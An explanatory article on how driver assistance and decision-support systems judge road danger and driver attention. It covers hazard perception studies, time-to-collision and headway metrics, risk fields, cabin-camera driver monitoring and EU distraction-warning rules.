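# Driver risk awareness and AI decision support: how assistance systems can improve safe driving

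## What drivers fail to notice and how a car can help

Driver assistance systems use cameras, radar and other sensors to help people drive more safely. Some brake or steer. Others, called decision support, provide information, warnings or advice and leave the driving to the driver. Decision support usually makes drivers aware of a danger sooner than they would have been alone. Many crashes begin when a driver notices a danger late, misjudges it or never sees it, and in town traffic even small delays matter.

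Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps into the road 35 m ahead. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to see the pedestrian, grasp what is happening and get a foot onto the brake, the car covers 20.8 m before it starts to slow. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes another 13.8 m (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration), so the car stops after about 34.6 m, less than half a metre from the pedestrian.

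Now suppose the same driver, in the same situation, takes 2.5 seconds to respond, perhaps because of a glance at a phone. The car travels 34.7 m before the brakes engage and hits the pedestrian at about 49 km/h. With a response time of 2.0 seconds, the impact is at about 34 km/h. Decision support is meant to make the driver aware of the danger one second earlier.

When the pedestrian steps out, the car is 2.5 seconds away. A warning at that moment can return a distracted driver's attention to the road, but it does little for a driver who was already watching and will still need 1.5 seconds to react. To help the attentive driver, a system has to point out the danger before the pedestrian appears, for example by drawing attention to a bus at a stop that may be hiding someone about to cross.

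In *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested 35 drivers in a simulated city where some hazards developed in plain view and others came from behind a fence, a bus or a row of trees. Drivers were more likely to collide with the hidden hazards. About 94% braked for a pedestrian who emerged from behind the trees, but drivers generally braked with less time left before impact for pedestrians than for cyclists or other cars. The drivers were all between 21 and 32 years old, and results from a simulator may not apply fully to real streets, but these drivers tended to brake late, as in the worked example.

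### Perceiving, understanding and foreseeing

Hazard perception is the skill of spotting early a situation that may require the driver to slow down or steer. Researchers usually measure it with video clips of traffic. Test-takers press a button or touch the screen when they see a hazard developing, and faster responses score higher. Britain and several Australian states require learners or new drivers to pass a test like this.

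Situation awareness is a broader idea, and it came to road research from aviation. The psychologist's shorthand for it is knowing what is going on. The best-known account, by Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels, which the bus can illustrate:

- Perception: the driver sees a bus standing at a stop.
- Comprehension: the driver understands that passengers are getting off and that some may want to cross.
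- Projection: the driver foresees that someone may step out from in front of the bus in the next few seconds.

A driver can fail at any level of awareness. For example, a driver can see a bus clearly but still be surprised by what happens next because they didn't think about what it might do.

De Zwart, Jansen and colleagues (2025), including Endsley, distinguish hazard perception from situation awareness in their position paper *When is more actually better?*. Hazard perception covers only potential hazards, while situation awareness also includes the next turning, changes in the road layout and road users who pose no threat. Risk awareness, the main concern of decision support, is the part of situation awareness that covers what could cause harm and how soon.

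Better awareness makes safe driving more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a driver who foresees a hazard may still brake clumsily and one who misses it may avoid a crash by luck. A meta-analysis by Endsley, cited by de Zwart and colleagues, gives some idea of how strong the link is. It pooled studies that asked people directly about the situation they were in, and with one common technique the answers correlated with task performance at about 0.46. Squaring that figure suggests that awareness accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in performance. The studies covered aviation, submarine management and process control as well as driving, so the correlation for driving alone could well be different.

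The same paper reports that people's ratings of their own situation awareness track their confidence and do not correlate with objective measures of what they know. This is a problem for anyone designing a warning, because a driver who has missed something generally does not feel that they have missed it, and so will not look for help.

### Dangers unseen and dangers accepted

Suppose two drivers pass a bus at 50 km/h. One has not thought about pedestrians, while the other has but reckons that hardly anyone ever steps out there. Their driving looks the same, but they need different help. A car can tell the first driver that a pedestrian might step out. The second driver already knows this, so to change that driver's behaviour, a message would have to change their judgment of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or how well they would cope.

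Psychologists build this difference into their models. In *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness*, Malone and Brünken (2021) use a model with four components: detecting the hazard, appraising the threat, selecting an action and carrying it out. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026), written for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, gives a finer breakdown. There, appraisal includes how much risk drivers are willing to accept and their opinion of their own ability (the more capable they feel, the less dangerous the scene looks to them).

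The ordinary button-press test can't distinguish drivers who see a hazard late from those who see it promptly but wait to press until it looks serious. Several studies in the Austroads review found that people who rate a clip as less risky also respond to it more slowly. A newer kind of test avoids much of this problem by stopping the video just as a hazard becomes identifiable and having drivers predict what happens next. Willingness to take risks should matter much less in this test, and experienced drivers still tend to do better than novices. This is fairly good evidence that part of the gap between them comes from what they notice and foresee.

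Drivers also knowingly accept danger in road tests of real systems. Engineers at Renault, the French carmaker, built a system that alerts drivers to risks ahead, and Koustanaï, Langlois and Haué (2024), in *Technology for Improved Drivers' Safety*, describe how 12 company employees responded to it on public roads. The car sounded an alert when a driver began to cross a solid line. Six of the drivers set off the alert while passing a cyclist or a parked vehicle, and they found it useless and very annoying. They knew about the line but did not think that crossing part of it was dangerous.

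### Experience, skill and crashes

Novices are the obvious candidates for help. Malone and Brünken summarise earlier work in which inexperienced drivers adapted their visual scanning to the conditions less than experienced drivers did, and failed to watch places where a hazard was likely to emerge. In one of the studies that Raftery and Wundersitz review, both novice and experienced drivers could identify hazards accurately, and the main difference was how fast they did it. According to *Hazard Perception in Driving*, an overview in a psychology journal, this skill appears to take decades of driving to acquire.

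Not every study finds a difference between novice and experienced drivers. The Austroads review lists many that did and three that did not, one of which compared 130 novices with only 28 experienced drivers. Definitions also vary, with some researchers counting people with almost eight years of driving as novices and others counting people with one year as experienced. In Malone and Brünken's own experiment, 80 drivers faced six hazard scenarios in a simulator, and the experienced and inexperienced drivers drove similarly. Novices are probably worse on average, but years since the driving test are a poor guide to what a particular driver will miss on a given drive.

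Drivers who do poorly on hazard perception tests tend to crash more often. The best single estimate in the Austroads review comes from Boufous and colleagues (2011), who linked official test results and police crash records for 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales. Drivers who had failed the test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.63), though the extra risk was confined to men. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing...*, found that Queensland drivers who scored below a pass mark the researchers derived from the data were 25% more likely to crash in the following year (interval 6% to 48%). The study relied on drivers' own reports of their scores and crashes.

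Other results are weaker. In an American study of new drivers, test scores did not correlate with police-reported crashes over the next 12 months. *Hazard Perception in Driving* reports that introducing the British test reduced crashes other than low-speed ones by 11.3%, while Raftery and Wundersitz put the reduction at 3%, apparently from the same survey. On balance, there seems to be a modest link between test performance and crashes. Some of that link may have little to do with noticing hazards, since Raftery and Wundersitz point out that people could also fail repeatedly because they like taking risks or have trouble understanding the test's language.

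Training courses improve hazard perception, with moderate to large effects in the meta-analysis *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education* by Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues (2024). Evidence that they reduce crashes has been harder to find. In *Driver2020*, a randomised trial for the British government, Weekley, Helman and colleagues (2024) offered one group of learners three online training modules. Collisions in the first year of driving hardly differed between the 769 people in that group and the 925 in the control group. But few learners took up what the trial offered, so the result is better evidence about the effect of offering voluntary courses than about the effect of completing them.

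A car that points out hazards can help drivers without making them more skilled, because it can supply the information they missed where they need it. The studies linking skill to crashes cannot show that dashboard prompts substitute for skill, which only tests of the systems themselves can establish.

### Informing, warning, advising and intervening

Assistance comes in four kinds, which differ in urgency and in who controls the car.

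| Kind | Example | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | An icon shows a sharp bend ahead | The driver, if action is needed |
| Warning | An urgent sound marks a dangerous lane change | The driver, at once |
| Advising | A message suggests a lower speed for the bend | The driver, who may decline |
| Intervening | The car brakes because a collision is close | The car |

Decision support covers the first three. Forward collision warning, an alert that the car is about to hit something ahead, belongs to it, and automatic emergency braking does not, although many cars have both and run them from the same sensors. (Partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching the road, changes the driver's job more deeply than any of the four.)

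Renault's system moves from one kind of assistance to the next as a danger gets closer. From about 15 to 6 seconds ahead, the driver gets information through an icon and a soft sound. From about 6 to 4 seconds, a yellow light at the bottom of the windscreen points towards the danger. At about 4 seconds, the light flickers and an urgent sound goes off. Automatic braking is kept in reserve. At 50 km/h, 15 seconds is a little over 200 m and 4 seconds is about 56 m, so even the last alert is meant to come well before the 35 m in the worked example. To alert the driver that early, the system has to treat the bus as the hazard while the pedestrian is still out of sight.

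Grading by urgency makes sense partly because a display that works well in a calm moment can work badly in an emergency. De Zwart and colleagues cite an experiment with three interface designs in which the design that performed best in hazardous scenes performed worst in critical ones, where the driver had to step in.

### From sensing to driver action

All decision support systems follow the same sequence of steps, although simple ones skip some. Machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples, can be used at any step.

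1. Estimate the danger. Neural networks trained on labelled images pick out pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and other models predict where they will go.
2. Estimate what the driver has noticed. A cabin camera films the face, and a trained model infers where the driver is looking or whether the eyelids are drooping.
3. Decide whether to speak. Often this is a fixed threshold that an engineer has set, for example on time to collision, the seconds until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction. A model can also learn the threshold from records of how drivers respond.
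4. Choose the message. Most cars pick from a small stock of sounds, lights and icons. Language models can compose a sentence about the scene in front of the car.
5. See what the driver does. Braking, steering and glances show whether the message worked, and those records can train the earlier steps.

Much of the process can still be manual. Koustanaï and colleagues reused scene-understanding software that Renault had developed for automated driving, but they listed the risky bends and pedestrian crossings by hand. The system used building positions from a government map to find places where a bend could hide a pedestrian, and assumed that one was there.

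The trial also shows that a message can fail even when the first step succeeds. At the listed pedestrian crossing, the icon was correct and drivers knew what it depicted. But none of the 12 thought the place posed more than a very low risk, and nine said the message had no effect on their behaviour. The crossing was obvious to them, or they were already dealing with the people around it. The system lacked the second step, an estimate of what the driver had already seen. Some drivers themselves said that collision alerts would be most useful when they were distracted.

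At the bus stop, by contrast, the ten drivers who encountered the situation rated the alert 8.5 out of 10 for relevance. All ten already considered overtaking the bus very risky, mainly because of oncoming traffic they could not see, and only half were thinking of pedestrians. The experimenter had asked them to switch on the indicator without pulling out, so it is not known whether the alert would have stopped a driver from overtaking. The ratings could also somewhat mislead designers, because drivers across the three locations valued messages more when they already felt at risk, although drivers who feel perfectly safe have the most to gain from a warning.

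## How the system judges that a situation is dangerous

The Renault trial relied partly on a list of risky bends and crossings that engineers had drawn up by hand. A car that has to find danger anywhere must use sensor data, and it generally does so in four stages. It detects nearby road users, tracks them, predicts where they will go and scores how dangerous the outcome could be. Each stage uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake can cause the system to give a wrong warning or fail to warn the driver.

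### From sensor data to a score

Detection starts with raw readings from sensors such as cameras and radar. A neural network picks out road users in the camera images. Radar sends out radio waves, and the echoes show how far away an object is and, from the shift in their frequency, how fast it is approaching. Cameras are better at telling a pedestrian from a signpost, but radar works better in darkness and fog, so many cars combine the two. Some add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

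Tracking links detections over time, so that the system treats a cyclist in successive images as the same person and can estimate their speed and direction. A common tool is the Kalman filter, a calculation that predicts an object's current position, compares the prediction with the new measurement and produces an estimate between the two. This smooths out noise but slightly delays the response when someone suddenly changes direction.

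Prediction extends each track into the future. The simplest version assumes that all road users keep their present speed and direction. Scoring then compares the car's own path with everyone else's and produces a number. Researchers call these numbers criticality metrics or surrogate safety measures, because they stand in for crashes, which are too rare to study directly in most recordings. The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) describes more than 20 of them.

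### Formulas for the car ahead

A car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), 40 m behind another travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), closes the gap at 11.1 m/s.

- Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed: 40 ÷ 11.1 = 3.6 seconds.
- Time headway is the gap divided by the following car's own speed: 40 ÷ 27.8 = 1.4 seconds.
- Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just avoid a collision. It equals the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap: 11.1² ÷ (2 × 40) = about 1.5 m/s².

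Braking at 1.5 m/s² is gentle, about a fifth of the hard braking in the earlier pedestrian example, but it is enough only if the driver brakes at once. After a response time of 1.5 seconds, the gap has shrunk to 23 m and the driver must brake at 2.6 m/s². If the car ahead is also braking, at 3 m/s², the following driver needs to brake at about 4.5 m/s² from the start.

When two cars are both travelling at 100 km/h with 15 m between them, the closing speed is zero, so time to collision is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. But headway is only 0.54 seconds. If both cars can brake equally hard and the one in front makes an emergency stop, the driver behind has to start braking within 0.54 seconds to avoid hitting it, which few drivers can do.

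Headway has the opposite weakness because it does not include the speed of the car ahead. In the table below, the following car always travels at 100 km/h, and its headway is the same in the first and last rows.

| Car ahead | Gap | Time to collision | Time headway | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 40 m | 3.6 s | 1.4 s | 1.5 m/s² |
| 100 km/h | 15 m | Infinite | 0.54 s | 0 |
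| Stationary | 40 m | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 9.6 m/s² |

In the last row, a car that can brake at only 7 m/s² will crash unless the driver steers around the obstacle. Headway is still easy to measure and explain. According to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, authorities in several countries use it in their advice to drivers and as a basis for fines.

Required deceleration doesn't account for road grip. If ice limits braking to 2 m/s², the gentle 1.5 m/s² required in the first example is three quarters of the maximum, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond will crash. One remedy is to divide the required deceleration by the available deceleration. A result of 1 or more means braking alone can't prevent the collision. But this requires an estimate of grip, which is hard to get before the wheels start to slip.

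Some real near misses also involve cars following closely at high speed. Lu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, tested six measures on 85 rear-end conflicts from an American study that recorded everyday driving. They used the drivers' braking to class 28 conflicts as high-risk and 57 as lower-risk, then set each measure to catch all 28 high-risk events. Time to collision needed a threshold of 4.5 seconds to do this, compared with the 1.5 to 3 seconds commonly used. It could barely detect one high-risk event in which two fast cars were travelling at nearly the same speed.

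At 4.5 seconds, time to collision also flagged 50 of the 57 lower-risk events. Nearly all of these were near misses too, so the figure is of little use for estimating how often a driver would get a needless warning on an ordinary trip. But it suggests that time to collision is poor at ranking conflicts by severity.

Another of the six measures is based on what would happen if the car ahead braked to a stop. When both cars are travelling at the same speed, the situation counts as dangerous if the headway is shorter than the driver's reaction time, which Lu and colleagues set at 1 second. That includes the pair of cars 15 m apart, along with any others less than a second apart. This measure flagged 55 of the 57 lower-risk events.

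### Predicting where others will go

Following another car is close to a one-dimensional problem, but in town traffic paths often cross, and time to collision can then be erratic. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is travelling at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian 35 m ahead is 2 m from its path and walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. The car arrives in 2.5 seconds, but the pedestrian needs 2.7 seconds to get clear, so time to collision is 2.5 seconds. If the tracker instead estimates the walking speed at 1.6 m/s, the pedestrian is clear after 2.4 seconds and time to collision becomes infinite, although hardly anyone would call that situation safe.

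One solution is to calculate how close the two road users will come and when, which is useful even if their paths just miss. In *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that time to collision represents danger as approaching along a line, although people avoid collisions in two dimensions. They propose measuring the acceleration that road users jointly need to avoid a collision.

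These judgments all depend on a forecast of where people are heading. A cautious system could consider every physically possible movement and assume the worst one. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* includes a measure that does this, called worst time to collision. It misses very few dangers, but it flags almost anyone standing on a pavement as a threat because they could step into the road.

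Learned path prediction falls between assuming that people will carry straight on and assuming the worst. Engineers give a model a few seconds of everyone's movements from recorded traffic, often with the layout of lanes and crossings, and adjust it to bring its forecasts of the next few seconds closer to what people actually did. Many models produce several possible paths, each with a probability. For someone who has just got off a bus, the output might be an 80% chance of walking along the pavement and a 20% chance of crossing in front of the bus. A formula based on present speed and direction would show no danger until the person turned towards the road.

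These models tend to be weakest in dangerous scenes, where warnings matter most. Such scenes are rare, so the training data contain few of them, and a model can score well on average while forecasting a near miss badly. *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) gives this weakness as a reason for judging risk without forecasting exact paths.

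### Risk fields

A risk field spreads danger over the space around road users, a little like the height lines on a map. The car's risk at any moment is the height of the field where it is, or where it soon will be. One version, which Lu and colleagues included in their comparison, has this formula:

risk = ½ × M × β² × Δv² × p

Here M is the mass of the driver's own car, β is the other vehicle's share of the combined mass, Δv is the difference in speed and p is the probability of a collision. The part before p is an energy that represents how bad the crash would be. For two cars of 1,500 kg with a speed difference of 11.1 m/s, it is about 23 kilojoules, so a 10% chance of collision gives a risk of 2.3 kilojoules. Doubling the speed difference quadruples the risk. If the other vehicle is a 15-tonne lorry, the energy rises to about 76 kilojoules, whereas time to collision does not take the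 other vehicle's mass into account.

The method treats the other driver's acceleration as random, with moderate values more likely than extreme ones, and calculates the probability that the two vehicles will be in the same place at a chosen future moment. The result depends heavily on which moment is chosen. Lu and colleagues used 1.5 seconds. For the two cars at 100 km/h with a 15 m gap, the front car would have to brake at about 13 m/s² to close the gap in that time, which is more than ordinary brakes can manage, so the field shows almost no risk. If the front car braked at 7 m/s² and the driver behind did nothing, they would collide after about 2.1 seconds. Looking further ahead would help here, but a method that checks only one moment can then miss an earlier collision. Lu and colleagues suggest checking several moments in turn.

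In their tests, which used only the probability part of the formula, the risk field was as accurate as time to collision and less affected by sensor errors. But it was by far the slowest of the six measures, taking about 3.2 seconds for a set of calculations that took 0.23 milliseconds with time to collision. Better software or a faster chip could narrow that gap, but a car has to repeat the calculation many times a second for every road user around it.

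Other risk fields describe danger as a driver feels it. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) models the area ahead where a driver would expect a collision, whose width varies with distance and steering angle, and combines it with the physical severity of a crash. The paper also notes that time to collision and headway depend heavily on thresholds, so risk appears to jump in steps, whereas a field can show it building up gradually. The paper uses its field to pick out dangerous scenes for testing automated cars, so the field may not work well as a trigger for warnings.

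### Scores learned from ordinary driving

Crash recordings are scarce, so Jiao and colleagues trained their model only on ordinary driving, without risk labels. The model learns how much space road users normally keep in a given context, such as a particular combination of speeds and directions. It then scores a new situation by how far the spacing falls below that norm. A 15 m gap is normal in a queue at a traffic light but very unusual at 100 km/h, where it can raise the score even if the cars aren't getting closer.

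Jiao and colleagues tested the score on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the score catches dangerous events without flagging safe ones, was 0.90, compared with 0.82 for a two-dimensional version of time to collision. The score identified danger a median of 2.6 seconds before impact. Adding data on weather and lighting further improved its performance.

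An unusual gap isn't always dangerous, though, and a habit that most drivers share can be. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) raises the related objection that such scores may not rise and fall with the real risk, because their values come mainly from modelling assumptions and haven't been calibrated directly against collisions.

Models can also be trained on crashes themselves. Some take dashcam video and give every frame a risk score, without separate stages for tracking and prediction. According to *RiskProp* (2026), earlier models of this type often showed a peak in risk well before any clear danger. *RiskProp* requires people to mark only the moment of collision in each training video, and it constrains how the score can change from frame to frame. On two collections of crash videos, it produced fewer early peaks and a steeper rise near the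 crash. Because these models go straight from video to a score, the system may be unable to show the driver where the danger is.

### Thresholds that adapt

The system judges a situation to be dangerous only when its score crosses a threshold, and there is no agreement on where to set that threshold. The first worked example (3.6 seconds) is safe under a 3-second limit but dangerous under the 4.5-second limit that Lu and colleagues arrived at. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) cites a study that set its threshold at 1.15 seconds, based on the pattern of conflicts it had recorded, and concludes that thresholds are specific to the site and the study.

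Context accounts for some of this. Heavy rain calls for a larger gap, and so might a tired driver. Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, developed thresholds that shift during a trip. They used recordings of 39 Belgian drivers in their daily lives, with 7,163 trips and about 2,460 hours of driving. Every second, their software looked back over the previous five seconds and ahead over the next two. (In a moving car, a model would have to predict those two seconds.)

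The researchers tried two signs of risk. One was harsh braking, acceleration or cornering. The other was headway weighted by speed, so that a short gap is ignored in slow traffic and counts fully at high speed. A headway below 0.6 seconds fell into the most serious band, which would include the second worked example. The software converted the chosen sign into a score between 0 and 1 and classified a moment as risky if the score exceeded a threshold, which started at 0.5. It raised the threshold when the last few seconds had been erratic, to avoid reacting to noise, and lowered it when the models that predicted risky moments performed worse than their best so far.

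When tested on drivers they had not seen, the models did much better for speed-weighted headway than for harsh events. They classified about 98% of moments correctly for headway and 84% to 88% for harsh events. On a stricter measure, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.83 for headway and 0.4 for harsh events.

Because the risky moments that the models had to predict came from the headway and harsh-event scores themselves, these figures are evidence that software can recognise close following, but not that it can recognise the run-up to a crash. The threshold also decides which moments count as risky, so it can drift to wherever the label is easiest to predict. Kalantari and colleagues did not directly compare adaptive thresholds with fixed ones, leaving it unclear whether shifting the threshold helps. The study does make a reasonable case that headway is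 a better sign of risk than harsh braking.

*Context-Aware Quantitative Risk Assessment Machine Learning Model for Drivers Distraction* (Fasanmade, Al-Bayatti and colleagues, 2026) combines data on the driver, the vehicle and the surroundings to class driving as safe, careless or dangerous. Its best model was 96.2% accurate, but the same difficulty arises because the classes come from a severity scale that the researchers built.

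Adapting to the driver can also make the system less safe. If it treats a driver's usual behaviour as the norm, someone who always follows 0.6 seconds behind the car ahead will get fewer warnings than a careful driver who does it once. It seems safer to adapt to things that change how much room the driver needs, such as rain or slow reactions, than to the driver's habits.

### Dangers with nothing to measure

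None of the formulas works for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. The sensors cannot detect the pedestrian, so the system cannot establish a track, predict a path or calculate a time to collision. It has to infer that someone might be there.

The system can judge danger from the scene. A camera can recognise a van parked at the kerb, and software can calculate which part of the pavement the van hides. The system can then assume that a pedestrian steps out from the edge of that area and calculate whether the driver could stop. If the car is 20 m away at that moment, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time from about 33 km/h. At 10 m, the limit is about 19 km/h. Most vans have nobody behind them, and few people would accept being told to pass every parked van at 19 km/h. The system therefore needs to estimate how likely a pedestrian is. A nearby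 school, a ball in the road or a bus with its doors open would suggest a higher likelihood.

Maps can supply part of that by showing schools, crossings and bends where buildings block the view. The Renault system found some of its risky places this way. Maps work in the dark and in fog, and they cover places far beyond the range of the sensors. But they can be out of date, and they can show only where pedestrians are common, not whether one is there now.

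When a van hides a person from the car's own sensors, the camera of an oncoming car may have a clear view of them, and that car can send the person's position by radio to others nearby. The system then has a measured position instead of a guess, provided that a suitably equipped vehicle is in the right place. The message also has to be recent, because someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m in half a second, which can be enough to take them from the pavement into the car's path.

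### How errors reach the driver

If each of the four stages handled 95% of dangerous situations correctly, and their errors were independent, the system as a whole would handle about 81% correctly. In practice the errors aren't independent, because a dark, wet night makes every stage harder.

Darkness and bad weather often delay detection without preventing it. In the earlier example, a driver who gets a warning when the pedestrian is 35 m away can barely stop in time. If the camera does not detect the pedestrian until 25 m, the warning comes 0.7 seconds later, and a driver who was relying on it hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. On a wet road, where braking is weaker, the impact is harder. If the camera never detects the pedestrian, the driver gets no warning, even if every later stage works perfectly, and cannot tell from the system that the road is not empty.

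Tracking errors are less obvious. In the recordings Jiao and colleagues used, some road users dropped out and were later picked up again. A tracker that loses a cyclist behind a lamp post may treat the cyclist as a new object when they reappear, and then need a few more measurements to establish their speed. Small errors in speed can also determine whether the driver gets a warning. With a 10 m gap and a closing speed of 2 m/s, time to collision is 5 seconds. If the sensor is off by 1 m/s, the system calculates either 3.3 or 10 seconds, and warns the driver only in the first case.

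Lu and colleagues added errors of roughly this size to their recordings. Of the six measures, the errors affected time to collision most, changing its accuracy score about five times as much as the risk field's. Even so, the change averaged only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because the threshold was so cautious that time to collision already flagged almost every event.

Prediction errors can produce warnings about events that never happen. For example, a pedestrian walks briskly towards the kerb, and the system predicts that they will cross and sounds an alert, but the pedestrian stops to wait. The system detected and tracked the pedestrian correctly, and a careful driver might have had the same worry. But the driver sees only someone standing at the side of the road, and may reasonably conclude that the system was wrong.

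## How the system judges what the driver has noticed

The Renault system could not detect what its drivers had already seen. Driver monitoring provides some of this information, usually through a cabin camera that measures where the driver's eyes are pointing and how far they are open. Software infers from these measurements whether the driver is distracted or drowsy, but it is harder to infer whether the driver has noticed a particular pedestrian.

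### From a face to a line of sight

The camera may sit on the steering column, beside the central screen or on the windscreen pillar. It generally works with infrared light, which the driver can't see, so it can film at night without dazzling anyone. The software then goes through roughly the same steps for every image:

1. A neural network finds the face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose.
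2. The spacing between these points shows which way the head is turned.
3. The position of the pupils shows where the eyes are pointing relative to the head. Combining the two gives a line of sight.
4. The software works out where that line meets the cabin (the windscreen, a mirror, the driver's lap) and times how long it stays there.

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of a European safety rating scheme for new cars, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which the eyes move but the face stays forward. A system that loses track of the eyes can still detect owl movements, but it will miss a driver who glances down at a phone without moving their head.

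The protocol counts a single look away from the road as a long distraction once it reaches a threshold that the carmaker sets between 3 and 4 seconds. It also covers repeated short glances that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. A driver typing a message at 50 km/h, for example, might repeatedly look down for two seconds and up for three. No single glance is long enough to count as a long distraction, but the total reaches 10 seconds at the end of the fifth. By then the car has travelled about 300 m, 139 m of it while the driver was looking down. The glances are added together only if three seconds of looking up is too short to reset the count, and carmakers set the reset time themselves.

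To earn points, a system must work for drivers of all skin tones, for drivers wearing face masks, and in light ranging from near darkness to bright daylight. It is allowed to fail when a hand on top of the steering wheel blocks the view, or when sunglasses let through less than 15% of the light the camera uses, but the car must then inform the driver within ten seconds.

### Detecting drowsiness

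Closed eyes are fairly easy to detect. Euro NCAP treats a closure of 1 to 2 seconds as a microsleep and one of 3 seconds or more as sleep. At 100 km/h, a car covers 28 to 56 m during a microsleep and 83 m in 3 seconds.

To warn drowsy drivers early, many systems calculate the share of the past minute or so in which the eyes were at least 80% closed, since tired people blink slowly and their eyelids droop. The software must account for how wide the driver's eyes normally open, because one person's alert eyes can look half closed by another's standard. Euro NCAP requires systems to cope with openings from 6 to 12 mm.

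Older systems infer drowsiness from steering and lane position instead of observing the driver. A drowsy driver makes fewer tiny steering corrections than a rested one and more large, sudden ones, and the car drifts more within its lane. Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) trace the development of these systems in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a review for the British agency that oversees driver and vehicle standards. In 2007, Volvo introduced a system that switched on at 65 km/h and used a forward-facing camera to follow the car's position between the lane markings. Mercedes-Benz followed in 2009 with a system based on steering movements and more than 70 other measurements, including crosswinds and the smoothness of the road.

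Wind and bumps can make an alert driver's steering resemble a tired driver's, and detecting drowsiness from steering is of little use in town. It also fails during partial automation, because the car is steering. In the laboratory studies that Deans and colleagues cite, camera systems detected drowsiness with an accuracy of 72% to almost 100%, while systems based on the car's movements had an accuracy as low as 62%. Many of those studies used artificial behaviour, such as volunteers pretending to yawn, so the camera figures are probably too high.

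A separate EU rule has required drowsiness warnings in all new vehicles since July 2024, and carmakers can satisfy it with steering data alone. The system must work at 70 km/h and above, and must detect at least 40% of drivers who have reached level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, at which staying awake takes some effort. A driver who gets no warning therefore has no good reason to conclude they are fit to continue.

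### Looking without seeing, and seeing without looking

Gaze is evidence mainly of perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. A driver who looks at a bus without thinking of pedestrians produces the same gaze data as one who is ready to brake for them.

A driver who is absorbed in a phone call or a worry may also look at a pedestrian without noticing them. Deans and colleagues point out that measuring gaze with a camera doesn't solve this problem, which is called cognitive distraction. They expect developers to try to extend camera systems to cover it.

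The system can also make the opposite error, because a driver can know about a cyclist without having looked directly at them. Peripheral vision is good at picking up movement. For display placement, Euro NCAP assumes that a driver looking straight ahead can readily perceive anything up to 30° to either side, which at 35 m would cover about 20 m on each side of the car. That figure isn't a measure of hazard perception, because noticing a pedestrian in traffic is different from noticing a light on the dashboard.

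Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. An error of 3° in the estimated line of sight amounts to 1.8 m at a distance of 35 m, which can be enough for the system to confuse a pedestrian with the parked van next to them. The same error hardly matters when the system only has to tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at their lap. This is one reason current systems are better at detecting inattention than at establishing what an attentive driver has seen.

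Some glances away from the road make drivers safer. Checking a mirror before changing lanes improves awareness, although it briefly leaves the road ahead unwatched. Euro NCAP's scoring allows for both effects by giving no points for distraction warnings when the driver is looking at a mirror or the instruments, while rewarding cars that make their collision or lane systems more sensitive during those glances.

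### The EU rule on distraction warnings

All new cars and vans in the EU must have a distraction warning system from 7 July 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) announced. New models have needed one since July 2024. Service Public's *New cars* (2026), a French government guide, confirms that owners of existing cars don't have to add one.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), now part of Regulation 2023/2590, require a car travelling at 50 km/h or more to alert the driver after at most 3.5 seconds of looking down into a defined zone. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Either limit can rise by up to 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that the carmaker has declared in advance.

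| Speed | Time limit | Distance travelled | Distance with the extra 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 s | 33 m | 42 m |
| 49 km/h | 6 s | 82 m | 102 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m | 69 m |
| 100 km/h | 3.5 s | 97 m | 139 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m | 181 m |

Because of the step at 50 km/h, a car just below that speed can travel 82 m before the alert, while one just above it can travel only 49 m. Carmakers are free to warn sooner.

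These distances are longer than the 35 m in the pedestrian example. If the pedestrian steps out just as the driver looks down, the car reaches them a second before the distraction alert is due. The alert can cut short a long glance and perhaps discourage the next one, but a driver looking down when a danger appears needs a forward collision warning or automatic braking.

The rule requires alerts only for gazes into a fairly small zone, which lies more than 30° below the driver's eye level and includes places such as the lap, the gear lever and low-mounted screens. The zone excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10° margin around them, and everything more than 55° to either side. The rule therefore doesn't require an alert for a driver who stares out of a side window, turns to face a passenger or reads a phone held up against the windscreen, though carmakers may add parts of the excluded areas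 to the zone.

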